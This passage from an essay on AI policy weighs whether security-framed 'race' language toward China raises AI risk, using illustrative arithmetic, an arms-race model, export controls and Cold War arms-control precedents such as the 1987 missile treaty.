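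Only the share of the added risk that advocates' language caused counts as harm here. If the whole race raises the risk by 40% and their language is responsible for a twentieth of that, it has added 2%, which is within the limit in the first row. If it is responsible for a fifth, it has added 8%, which is over that limit. A small chance of a large effect matters too, since a one-in-five chance that the language raises the risk by 50% is an expected increase of 10%.

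Export controls can lower the risk by slowing a rival. If security language raises the risk by 8% through rivalry but helps to keep controls that lower it by 5%, the net increase is about 2.6% (1.08 × 0.95 = 1.026). In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's first formula, safety depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. That product is 1.8 for three teams with enmity of 0.6 and 2 for two teams with enmity of 1, so removing a competitor makes things slightly worse if it raises enmity between the other two from 0.6 to 1. Chip controls probably don't remove China from the race anyway, since its laboratories have stayed fairly close behind despite them.

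Defenders of security language also point out that hawkish presidents made some of the most important arms-control agreements. Voters who distrusted the Soviet Union could trust these presidents not to give too much away. Richard Nixon, who had built his career on anti-communism, signed the first treaty limiting missile defences in 1972. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, and four years later signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. In 1990 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on a statement that sought to remove the incentives for a nuclear first strike. Katzke and Futerman cite this statement as a basis for thinking about AI.

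Reagan's treaty shows that hostile language need not rule out an agreement. But it came more than 40 years after the first atomic bomb, and after a near-disaster over Cuba in 1962, and there might not be that long to reach an agreement on AI. The treaty also let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could verify an AI agreement too, because a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That is doubtful while the companies building the most advanced systems also sell them to the public. China and the United States have also not agreed on inspections of each other's data centres.
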